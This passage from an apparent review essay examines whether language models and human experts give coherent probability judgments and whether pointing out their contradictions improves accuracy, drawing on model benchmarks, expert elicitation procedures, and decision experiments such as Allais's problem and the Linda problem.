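Gemini and GLM have the same average gap and nearly the same noise. GLM's contradictions scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging a few answers would remove most of them. Gemini's contradictions scatter around values other than zero, so averaging would still leave a gap. DeepSeek is almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few.

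The last column is calculated from the squares of the two columns before it. Confronting a model after asking each question only once is worrying because, even for DeepSeek, more than half of the squared gap from a single round is noise, and for the other models at least three quarters is. These estimates are rough because they rest on 83 comparisons. Opus's persistent gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.14, so Opus may be no more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. The 95% interval excludes zero only for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol. "Persistent" here means that the gap remains across three very similar wordings, which is a fairly mild test.

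No simple adjustment would remove the persistent gap between direct and computed answers. Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.14 above its computed ones and Gemini's averaged 0.11 below, but for most models these average differences account for little of the gap. The rest varies from item to item, so someone has to look at each contradiction separately.

Noise explains little of the incoherence in one other model, GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar, whose fifteen models differed about a hundredfold in incoherence, asked it each question about stock returns five times. It gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases, and averaging its answers barely reduced the Dutch-book profit. But they used identical prompts each time, so the answers might be somewhat less stable if the wording changed.

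### A model built to output probabilities

Jev, a closed model from the company TypeSafe, answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. Businesses can act on these probabilities automatically, for instance by flagging a claim when one passes a threshold. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether Jev's probabilities are consistent with one another. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. They asked Jev ten questions about each text, each in a separate request. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does *not* apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth question was which label applies.

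For comparison, they put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They obtained its probabilities both by asking the model to state them and by reading off how much probability it assigned to "yes" and to "no" as the first word of its answer.

The probabilities Jev gave to a label and its complement should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen, the sum was off by 0.122 using its stated probabilities and by 0.293 using its first-word probabilities. Jev's answers to identical requests vary slightly, but that variation alone would produce a gap of only 0.013.

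Qwen's first-word probabilities and its stated probabilities erred in opposite directions. Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when judged by its first-word probabilities. When the label was "entailment" (the text makes a given claim definitely true), these probabilities averaged 0.11 for the label and 0.42 for its negation, leaving almost half of the probability unassigned. When Qwen stated its probabilities, it accepted both in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10. So some of the incoherence comes from the method used to read the model's probabilities. Confronting a model means quoting its stated numbers back to it, so a contradiction in its first-word probabilities is poor grounds for doing so.

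Jev's good result on complements also hides a larger error in its probabilities for the three labels. When requested one at a time, these summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. The average probability for a single label was 0.380, but it must be one third for the three to sum to 1. This excess of 0.047 is counted once in a complement pair and three times in the sum of all three labels. A user who checked only complements would conclude that Jev was nearly coherent and miss the error that matters more in choosing among options.

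The contradictions were largest when Jev was unsure. The miss on complements averaged 0.142 when the probability Jev gave the label was within 0.2 of one half, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. Jev was much more coherent than this Qwen model, but Li and colleagues ran Qwen with reasoning switched off, so the comparison is little evidence of how coherent language models are at their best.

### Confidence in factual answers

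*Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) introduced CoherenceBench, a set of tests of a model's confidence in its own answers to factual questions. The benchmark's best-known result is that models are less confident about the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives the details needed to interpret this figure.

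Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen reasoning model on two-step questions like "Where was the director of this film born?" and on easier versions that supplied the director's name. They asked each version 16 times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. They reasoned that confidence should not fall when the name is supplied, because that removes a step, but it fell on 31% of the questions.

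This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it sounds. Matta and colleagues openly assume that a model's answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty, and only on that assumption is how often it repeats an answer a probability judgment. A perfectly coherent model could also fail the check. Suppose it wrongly believes that Steven Spielberg directed the film, and answers "Cincinnati", his birthplace, 16 times out of 16. If it is then told that the director was someone obscure, it has to guess, and its guesses differ. Its confidence has fallen, but it hasn't contradicted itself, because its earlier answers were about a different person.

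When the researchers had the model state its confidence instead, the rate fell to 4.9%. This was not an improvement, because nearly all the stated figures were close to 1, and so were their products. A question's possible answers exclude one another, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 1. The totals were off by about 5 on average, as if the model were almost certain of six different answers at once. For a model like this, the sum of its stated confidences is the implication worth displaying.

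Better calibration would not fix incoherence either. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A model that always reports its overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, even when it reports that rate for two incompatible answers. Matta and colleagues improved coherence more by training a model with a penalty for every Dutch book against it than by training on the Brier score.

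### What earlier models got wrong

In 2024 the errors looked human. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, and combined the separate answers into sums that the rules of probability set to zero. Two examples are:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

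P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

In people, sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms average close to zero. Sums with one extra plus term come out too high, and sums with two extra are too high by twice as much. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain it by a pull toward the middle. On their account a judge in effect imagines a few cases, counts how often the event happens, and blends the count with a prior expectation centred on one half. With N imagined cases, a prior of strength β and an underlying probability θ, the average answer is

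N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

If N is 8 and β is 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so 0.10 becomes 0.18 and 0.90 becomes 0.82. The 0.1 is added to every answer, so it cancels in a sum with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, but 0.1 remains if there is one more plus term than minus terms.

Under the same pull, the probabilities of two complementary answers still sum to 1 (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1), while those of three exclusive labels sum to 1.1 (0.8 + 0.3). Jev shows much the same pattern, with sums of roughly 1 for complements and more than 1 for three labels. The account also predicts that Jev underrates "one of the other two labels" by as much as it overrates a single label, and the figures are close, at 0.043 and 0.047. It doesn't explain why Jev's answers to questions containing "not" were about right on average, so the pull is at most part of the explanation.

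In the same year, Paleka and colleagues applied their ten checks to forecasts on two sets of questions, one from prediction markets and forecasting sites and the other generated from news articles. The table gives failure rates at the 110% threshold described earlier for o1-mini, which was one of the best reasoning models at the time. It also gives the correlation between violation size and Brier score across the forecasters they tested. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

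| Check | o1-mini failures: market, news | Correlation with Brier score: market, news |
|---|---|---|
| A and its complement sum to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question agree | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| A is no likelier than its consequence | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| "A and B" is within its limits | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
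| "A or B" is within its limits | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B\|A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| The same for three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Law of total probability | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

A forecaster that contradicted its own complements more than half the time was plainly not working from one stable set of probabilities.

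### What newer models have changed

Newer models have largely stopped making the elementary mistakes, at least on self-contained problems. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a questionnaire about which candidate would win which states, which 553 Americans had answered before the 2020 presidential election. GPT-5 played each participant, with matching age, education and region. The probabilities it gave an event and its complement summed to almost exactly 1. It sometimes rated "A and B" as more likely than one of the two events but, unlike people, never as more likely than both. Because GPT-5 was imitating voters, these answers may not match the ones it would give as itself.

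In Potash's tests, too, the probabilities that each of the seven models gave to the possible hidden states summed to within 0.02 of 1 for the typical item. The shared human-like bias is hard to find there, because the models lean in different directions.

Yuan and colleagues found less coherence in real forecasting, using a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searched the news before answering each question. For an event and its complement, the squared miss averaged 0.047, equivalent to being 22 percentage points off. For sets of three or more exclusive outcomes, it averaged 0.224. Researching each question separately probably contributed to the incoherence. If the search for "Will the bill pass?" turns up an optimistic article and the search for "Will the bill fail?" turns up a gloomy one, both forecasts may be sensible readings of what the model found. Potash's models, by contrast, saw the same records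 every time.

If two answers contradict each other because they rest on different evidence, a model confronted with only the two numbers lacks the information that would let it choose between them.

### Does a contradiction signal an error?

Coherent models tend to be accurate ones. Andrews and Sarkar ranked their fifteen models by Dutch-book profit and by Brier score, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the check on P(A) × P(B|A) correlated best with accuracy, at 0.92 on market questions. But the check on the law of total probability, the rule behind the wheat confrontation, correlated at only 0.20 on market questions and −0.11 on news questions. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes both this check and the complement check.

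Good models are good at many things, which may account for much of this. Paleka and colleagues found that errors on a general-knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.38 on news questions and 0.55 on market questions. ArbitrageForecaster, their automatic method of adjusting forecasts, made the forecasts more consistent but not reliably more accurate. Knowing that coherent models are usually better helps a user choose a model, but someone about to confront a model needs to know which of its answers to doubt.

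In Potash's data, each model's direct answers tended to be further from the truth on items with larger gaps. Across a model's items, the rank correlation between gap size and the direct answer's error ranged from 0.40 (Haiku) to 0.62 (GPT-6.1 Sol). When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was 0.1 or less.

Part of this correlation is bound to happen, as Potash points out. The gap can't be larger than the error in the direct answer plus the error in the computed one, so if the two answers are 1.0 apart, at least one is wrong by 0.5 or more. How much of the correlation this explains depends on how the errors are distributed. If they were independent, equally large on average and followed a bell curve, this alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.37. The lowest observed correlation is barely above that. Hard items could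 account for much of the rest, because they make every answer worse.

A small gap, however, does not guarantee that the direct answers are accurate. Where the gap was 0.1 or less, they were still wrong by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

A large gap also doesn't show which answer is wrong. The table covers the items with gaps above 0.5 and leaves out GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, which had only two and four such items, respectively.

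| Model | Items | Error of direct answer | Error of computed answer | Computed answer closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

These samples are small. Gemini's 64% is 16 items out of 25, which could easily be chance, although its average errors point the same way. Haiku's 28% is 9 out of 32, which is less likely to be chance. DeepSeek's average error was larger for its probabilities of the hidden state (1.06) than for its conditional probabilities (0.63). This resembles the version of the wheat example in which the 0.30 for the export ban was wrong and the direct estimate of 0.40 was right.

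## Does feedback on implications improve the judgments of human experts?

Statisticians were showing people the implications of their own judgments decades before anyone could try it on a language model. When a decision depends on a number that nobody can measure, and specialists' beliefs are the best guide to it, statisticians can use a structured procedure called *elicitation* to get probability judgments from those specialists. In several well-known versions, the statistician points out what else the expert's answers imply and offers a chance to revise them. There are good reasons for this step, but little evidence that it makes experts more accurate. There is better evidence for giving less weight to experts who contradict themselves, without asking anyone to revise.

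### An elicitation from start to finish

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a July 2014 workshop, with some details altered for clarity. The UK Department of Health wanted to know how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. Five experts estimated the percentage change in the rate per thousand people. A facilitator who knew about elicitation led them through SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, and left the medical questions to them.

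The experts spent the morning on training, a practice run and a dossier of evidence. Each expert then privately wrote down a range wide enough that a true value outside it would be very surprising. SHELF facilitators test such a range by asking the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. If the expert thinks the report must be mistaken, the range stands, but if the report sounds believable, the range is too narrow. This test already confronts experts, in a small way, with what their own judgments imply. An expert who writes down an upper limit of 10% has implied that 11% is barely credible, perhaps without having thought about 11%.

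The experts next gave their median and quartiles, the three values that divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts. They then revealed their answers, argued about them, and tried to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the argument. To help them, the facilitator picked three values and asked for the observer's probability that the change would be above or below each one.

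The group put the chance of a rise of more than 4% at 0.20, but in the private round only one of the five experts had given quartiles that implied a chance below 0.25. Nobody had asked them about 4% in that round, but an upper quartile above 4% implies at least a 25% chance of exceeding 4%. When the facilitator questioned the 0.20, the experts gave reasons and kept it. O'Hagan regrets that the written record omits this exchange. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the discussion had produced a good argument for 0.20 or had only made the group overconfident.

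The last step was to fit a curve to the three probabilities. The software could adjust only two parameters, so no curve matched all three exactly. The experts rejected a symmetric curve because it left out the skew in their beliefs. They chose a lognormal curve that started at −2%, and the facilitator pointed out that it gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2%. The experts didn't quite believe this implication, but they kept the curve because they thought such a fall unlikely enough to ignore, which is reasonable if no decision depends on the difference.

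The SHELF software's "feedback" command returns quantiles and probabilities from a fitted curve. By default, according to RDocumentation, it returns the curve's values for the quantiles the expert originally gave. Those values show how well the curve fits, but the facilitator has to request other points to learn whether the expert agrees with the rest of the curve.

People's estimates tend to drift toward a number they have just seen, which is called anchoring. SHELF therefore avoids suggesting any value to experts in the private round. O'Hagan tested anchoring on people attending training courses, with about 90 in each of two groups. Everyone estimated the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales were Muslim at the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million were. The group asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions.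 Experts who are shown an implied probability may likewise move toward it partly because of anchoring, and they may give it extra weight because a statistician calculated it.

### Asking for more judgments than necessary

An expert who gives only as many judgments as the calculation needs can't be caught in a contradiction. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, regard this as a naive but not unusual way of avoiding embarrassment. They describe a US defence official who had to estimate how many soldiers the Soviet Union had in Eastern Europe in November 1977. The official could take the figure from a thorough study in March 1976 and allow for growth since then, or take a reliable figure for one sector of Poland and divide it by that sector's share of the total. The two methods gave quite different answers, which pointed to different defence decisions, and the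 official would not have seen the conflict by using only one of them.

Extra judgments can also help to choose between curves. In 1980 Kadane and colleagues published an interactive method for regression problems, in which an expert predicts one quantity from several others. According to *Re-examining informative prior elicitation*, the method uses quantiles of the expert's predictions to estimate a multivariate t distribution, including its degrees of freedom, which determine how heavy the tails are.

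A simplified example shows how the tails come out of the answers. Suppose that an expert gives a median of 10 and an upper quartile of 12. As in the fusion example, curves with quite different tails fit both answers. The facilitator then asks for the value that divides the top quarter in half, and after that for the value that divides the top eighth in half, which is the 93.75th percentile. The useful quantity is the ratio of two distances:

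(93.75th percentile − median) / (75th percentile − median)

For a normal distribution the ratio is 2.27, which puts the 93.75th percentile at about 14.5. For a t distribution with three degrees of freedom the ratio is 2.76, which puts it at about 15.5. An answer of 15.5 therefore favours the t distribution, which has heavier tails. If the expert answers the same questions for several settings of the predictors, the ratios will probably differ, and the facilitator can ask the expert why.

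People are not good at judging the tails of a distribution. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a passenger to an airport, a trip that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time that they were 95% sure the trip would not exceed, and others a time that they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. They seem to have been unable to make a finer distinction than "very likely". A facilitator who derived further probabilities from such a bound would confront the expert with the implications of a number the expert hadn't meant precisely.

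Contradictions become harder to avoid when several quantities depend on one another. To measure the dependence, researchers can ask an expert for conditional medians, such as the median for Y if X turns out at its upper tertile, or for a *concordance probability*, the chance that two quantities both end up above their medians or both below. Suppose an expert gives 0.90 for the prices of wheat and maize, and 0.90 for maize and barley. Wheat and barley can land on opposite sides of their medians only if maize lands on the opposite side from one of them, and the chance of that is at most 0.10 + 0.10. The concordance probability for wheat and barley must therefore be at least 0.80, whatever the shape of the distributions, so an expert who gives 0.60 for that pair has contradicted the first two answers.

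In SHELF, the facilitator is responsible for helping the experts resolve conflicts between their judgments. The procedure in *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* (2017) uses the concordance probability differently, with a concordance question as feedback while experts estimate a correlation. But O'Hagan notes that there is essentially no research on which judgments about two quantities people make most reliably. When a concordance probability conflicts with a conditional median, the facilitator therefore has little basis for trusting one over the other.

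### Contradictions as measurement error

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare the problem to surveying. A surveyor's measured angles and distances never quite satisfy the laws of geometry. The surveyor assumes that each reading contains a small error and looks for the consistent set of distances that best fits the readings. Lindley and colleagues propose treating an expert the same way, by supposing that the expert has coherent underlying beliefs and that each stated probability is a noisy reading of one of them.

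In one of their examples, a judge puts the chance of a major energy crisis in the United States within ten years at 0.70. The same judge puts it at 0.50 if effective new ways of using solar energy arrive and 0.80 if they don't, and the chance that they arrive is 0.50. The conditional judgments imply 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, so there are two estimates of the same probability.

To combine them, suppose that the chance of new solar methods is known exactly and that the three other numbers have independent errors with the same variance, σ². The direct estimate then has variance σ². The indirect one is an average of two readings, so its variance is (0.5² + 0.5²)σ², or half as much. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance makes the indirect one count double:

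(0.70 + 2 × 0.65) / 3 ≈ 0.67

The variance of the result is a third of σ², as if the judge had given three independent answers to the original question. This large gain from two extra questions depends heavily on the errors being independent, and they probably aren't, since the same worries about oil would affect all three answers. With correlations of 0.5 between the errors, the reconciled figure is still 0.67, but its precision (the inverse of the variance) rises by only half instead of tripling.

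Unlike ordinary projection, this approach can account for some answers being less reliable than others. The table applies it to the wheat judgments. The third column assumes the same typical error in all four numbers. The fourth assumes that the typical error in the probability of the ban is three times as large as in the others.

| Judgment | Stated | Equal errors | Ban three times as uncertain |
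|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| High price if there is a ban | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| High price if there is no ban | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| High price | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

If we know the 0.30 was a guess, we apply most of the correction to it. In the version of the story where the true chance of a ban is 0.75, this is a clear improvement, although the reconciled figure is still well below that.

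The expert has to indicate how shaky each estimate is. Lindley and colleagues had a subject estimate the probability that he would die from each of five causes. The five estimates had to sum to 1 but came to 0.83, so treating them equally would add 0.034 to each. The researchers also asked him for a range around each estimate. They took a wider range to mean a larger likely error, and so made larger corrections to the estimates with wider ranges.

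Even a perfect reconciliation recovers only what the expert believes. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its complement 0.30. The reconciled probability of the event is 0.65, but a listener who knows how well this forecaster usually does should conclude 0.77. In the extreme case, a weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 before every wet day and 0.4 before every dry one, so a listener who knows this pattern can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6. Because the forecaster is already coherent, feedback on implications would not turn the 0.6 into a 1, and only a comparison with past weather could.

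Lindley and colleagues also consider confronting the expert with the inconsistency and letting the expert resolve it in whatever way seems best. They accept that this would often be good enough. They prefer an explicit model because it shows what information a reconciliation requires, though they admit that some of that information may be very hard to get from real experts.

Their account also assumes that there is an underlying belief to recover. That is plausible for a doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients, but less so for someone who had never connected solar energy with oil shortages until the facilitator brought it up. Such a person may form a belief for the first time while answering. The revised answer is then a new judgment, which could be better or worse than the old one, rather than a more accurate report of a belief they already held.

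Human experts also remember what they said. An expert asked the same question five times will give nearly the same answer each time, so the statistician can't average away the noise, which Potash could partly do with models. Asking related questions and comparing the implications of the answers is one of the few ways to get something like a second measurement of a person's judgment.

### What the experiments test

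The direct test would be to show half of a group of experts the implications of their answers, let everyone revise, and compare both halves' answers with the truth. Both halves get to revise because a second look might help by itself. O'Hagan explains that such tests are rare for elicitation methods in general because the true values seldom become known, and a proper trial would need many experts, randomly assigned, judging many different quantities. Most of the experimental evidence concerns small parts of the elicitation process and comes from people who aren't experts, often psychology students. O'Hagan calls the comparison of whole procedures a neglected area of research.

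Researchers have studied other kinds of feedback much more, and it is easy to misapply those findings to feedback on implications. Unlike implications, the other kinds give a forecaster outside information, such as what happened, how accurate the last fifty forecasts were, or what other forecasters think.

*Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* (Legerstee and Franses, 2011) reviews laboratory studies of these other kinds of feedback. Telling forecasters the outcomes usually helps least, apparently because they can't separate their own systematic errors from bad luck. Statistical information about the quantity they are forecasting usually helps most. The kind most similar to feedback on implications is "cognitive process feedback", which tells forecasters how they have been making their forecasts. In one of the experiments reviewed, Remus and colleagues found no evidence that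 it added anything once people had the statistical information, and Balzer and colleagues had earlier reached the same result for probability forecasts. This is mild evidence against expecting much from feedback on implications, though describing someone's habits is different from pointing out a contradiction.

Legerstee and Franses' own study shows how hard it is to interpret feedback in practice. Twenty-one managers at a pharmaceutical company forecast monthly sales by adjusting the output of a statistical program. They then attended a session at headquarters that covered their past accuracy, their habit of adjusting upward, and the workings of the program. Before the session they adjusted more than 99.7% of the program's forecasts, and 57.1% of all forecasts went up. Afterwards the figures were 98.4% and 53.6%. Their forecasts had been less accurate than the program's by an average of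 1.8% of actual sales, and this fell to 0.2%, though the change was not statistically significant. (An absolute measure of error came closer to significance, with a p-value of 0.066.)

The study had no comparison group, the managers received three kinds of feedback at once, and the second period lasted only three months. The improvement, if it was one, also consisted largely of staying closer to the program. A manager who learned nothing about sales but became more deferential could have improved in the same way.

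Experiments with students in York came close to a direct test. *Supplementary material 2*, the design document, describes a plan to recruit 64 medical, nursing and midwifery students. Each student would play a practitioner who sees 6 to 13 patients a day, chooses one of two pills for them and learns how many recovered. Afterwards, the student would estimate what proportion of all patients the better pill would cure, and how uncertain that proportion was. Because the students would know about the pills only from a tiny earlier study and the game, the researchers could calculate what each student ought to believe.

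In the easier version, a student sees 25 days of results for the better pill, or roughly 240 patients. If 40% of them recover, the student should believe that the true recovery rate is close to 40%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The student's uncertainty can therefore be scored against a known correct value, which is usually not available for expert judgments.

Half of the elicitations would use quartiles. In the other half, students would place chips in bins, with more chips in the more likely ones. In both cases the software would respond with a message beginning "Your answers imply that" and invite a revision. In one example with chips, the message listed a 28% chance of a proportion between 40% and 50%, a 39% chance of 10% to 40%, and a 33% chance of 50% to 90%. These are strict implications because they come from adding up the student's own chips, without fitting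 a curve.

But the purpose was to compare quartiles with chips, so every student would get this feedback, and the comparison can't show whether it improved anything. Another experiment in the series examines how far students revise after seeing a summary of a group's answers, which is again a different kind of feedback. Adding a group that could revise without seeing any implications would have tested directly whether the feedback helped.

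The York game also shows a limit to what such messages can do. A student who saw 240 patients and spread the chips evenly from 10% to 90% would be far too uncertain, but the answers would be coherent, so the message would report no contradiction. It could help only if seeing the totals made the student think "that can't be right", and this design would not show whether that happens.

Elicitation and feedback can be useful for reasons other than accuracy. Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005), in *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*, observe that elicitation in practice brings statisticians closer to their clients and to colleagues who know the subject. An expert who has seen and accepted what a curve implies is also better able to object if somebody later misuses the curve. O'Hagan reports that experts using SHELF have never failed to agree on a distribution for the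 impartial observer. This suggests that the procedure is good at producing agreement, but it doesn't show whether the agreed distributions were good.

### Using incoherence without telling the expert

Getting an accurate answer from a group of experts may not require telling them about their contradictions. In 2013 Karvetski and colleagues tested this on 58 undergraduates, who gave probabilities for four statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. One set of statements was that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. The two men can't both have been first, so the probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was one of them.

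Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these answers. They first moved each student's answers to the nearest coherent set and recorded the distance, ι. Then they averaged the students' repaired answers, with less weight on those who had needed more repair. One of their weighting formulas is

weight = e^(−βι)

where β sets how severely incoherence counts against a judge. Suppose one student gives Armstrong 0.70, Aldrin 0.40 and "one or the other" 0.80. The first two add up to 1.10, which is 0.30 too much, and the nearest coherent answers are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.90. All three moved by 0.10, so ι = √(3 × 0.10²) = 0.173. With β = 10, the student's weight is 0.18. A second student who says 0.95, 0.05 and 1.00 is coherent and gets a weight of 1. The weighted average for Armstrong is 0.90, compared with 0.78 if both students count equally.

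Weighting reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4% compared with an equal-weighted average. Both averages used repaired answers, so this gain was in addition to any benefit from the repair. But this figure is the best result from many combinations of formula, severity and group size, and the groups of 100 that produced it came from repeatedly resampling about 30 students.

The method worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. In one experiment, students saw all four statements about a topic in a row. In the other, they went through all the other topics before returning to the first. Students who knew the relevant fact, such as who walked on the moon first, could still give coherent answers without trying, but the spacing made it difficult for the others to stay consistent. When the statements were together, students could make their answers consistent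 whether or not they knew the fact, so coherence was a weaker sign of knowledge.

Coherence was mostly a sign of knowledge about the particular topic rather than of general clear-headedness. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the *other* 59 topics, the gains were small with spaced questions and almost zero with grouped ones.

A second set of data showed a larger gain. In a task that Wu and colleagues had designed, 2,858 people received some probabilities about two species of turtle on a fictional island and had to work out others. Weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 38.0%. But the correct answers followed from the given numbers by Bayes' rule, so a coherent answer was more or less a correct one. In this task, people who were coherent on one kind of probability also tended to be accurate on another.

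The two tasks suggest that feedback on implications should help human judges who already have the information they need. In the turtle island task, someone who learned that their answers broke Bayes' rule could find the right answer if they kept to the numbers they had been given. But learning that their three probabilities for the moon landing didn't add up wouldn't tell someone who stepped out first. Forecasters can face both kinds of problem. They may combine good component estimates badly, which an implication could expose, or they may lack a fact that they can't get by rearranging their existing estimates.

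Weighting by coherence has the same weakness as the consistency checks on models, since it favors people who answer 0.50 to everything. Four participants in the turtle experiments did this. Their answers were perfectly coherent but wrong by about 0.25 on average. Under the most severe weighting, a large group was more likely to include one of them, and the combined answer became slightly less accurate. For the same reason, Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they ignored the complement rule.

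Feedback would create more such cases. Once students learn that the figures for Armstrong and Aldrin must add up to the third figure, they can all satisfy the rule, and their coherence no longer separates those who know the answer from those who don't. To use both methods, a statistician would have to calculate the weights from the answers the experts gave before seeing any implications.

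## Do people shown a contradiction correct it or merely comply?

Psychologists and economists have been confronting people with their own contradictions since the 1960s, mostly in choices between gambles and only occasionally in probabilities. The difference affects what counts as a correction. Probabilities that break the rules of probability can't all be right, but someone whose choices conflict may have a good reason for each, and there is no true answer to score them against. These experiments are therefore indirect evidence about probability judgments. Their advantage over the research on expert elicitation is that several were designed to test whether people revise only to please whoever is asking.

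### Savage's rule and Allais's objection

One of the first people to face such a confrontation was Leonard Savage, a statistician who had proposed a set of rules for rational choice. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount that Savage broke his own theory when he first met a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and then convinced himself that he had made an error. In a common version of the problem, a person will draw one of 100 tickets and has to make two choices, X and Y:

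| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| X, risky | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Y, safe | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Y, risky | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose the safe option in X and the risky one in Y. But if you cover the last column, X and Y are the same choice. Under Savage's *sure-thing principle*, a result you would get either way should not affect which option you pick, so you should choose the safe option both times or the risky one both times. Allais thought the mixed pattern was reasonable because a cautious person may put a special value on certainty, and only X offers a certain million.

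MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, gave business executives problems designed to make them break rules of this kind. The executives then read arguments for and against five rules, discussed them with MacCrimmon for about half an hour, and could change their answers. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, report that most of the choices agreed with the rules either at the start or after the discussion. But MacCrimmon could easily have given hints during the discussions, and several later researchers worried that he had steered the executives without meaning to.

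Slovic and Tversky, in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), used written arguments instead of a conversation. Their 29 participants chose between imaginary gambles like those in the table. Participants who had broken Savage's rule then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When everyone chose again, few changed their minds, and breaking the rule remained the most common pattern.

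In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky showed people the arguments for both sides before they chose. The participants rated the argument against Savage's rule as more convincing, yet most followed the rule in Allais's problem. This result is hard to interpret, but at the least, what people say about a principle is a poor guide to whether they will apply it.

A sample of 29 people choosing between imaginary gambles is weak evidence, but the main result held up when 147 people at the University of Osnabrück later went through the same steps for real money. Sixty broke the rule at first and 61 broke it at the end. The total barely changed because similar numbers switched in each direction. Of the 60 who had broken the rule, 32 switched to following it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31 adopted Allais's pattern after reading his argument, and two more switched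 to the reverse pattern (risky in X and safe in Y).

The kind of violation changed more than the number of violations. Before the arguments, the rule-breakers were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, which has no obvious argument in its favour. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 rule-breakers showed Allais's pattern. So people seem to have given up many violations they couldn't defend, and kept or adopted ones they had heard a decent reason for.

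### Arguments about the conjunction rule

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a similar test on probabilities. Participants read about Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. In one version, 142 students were asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which breaks the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A.

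Another 58 people saw an argument for each answer and picked the one they found more convincing. The valid argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but some women bank tellers are not feminists, and Linda could be one of them. The invalid argument was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Most people (65%) chose the invalid argument.

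These participants had an advantage over most people who receive feedback on their probabilities, because they read a valid argument for why the conjunction can't be more probable. But nobody had told them that their answers conflicted, and the experimenters presented a bad argument as if it deserved equal consideration. Some may also have thought the question was which description fitted Linda better. Even so, a correct one-sentence explanation of a rule of probability doesn't persuade everyone who reads it.

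### Rules that people had already chosen

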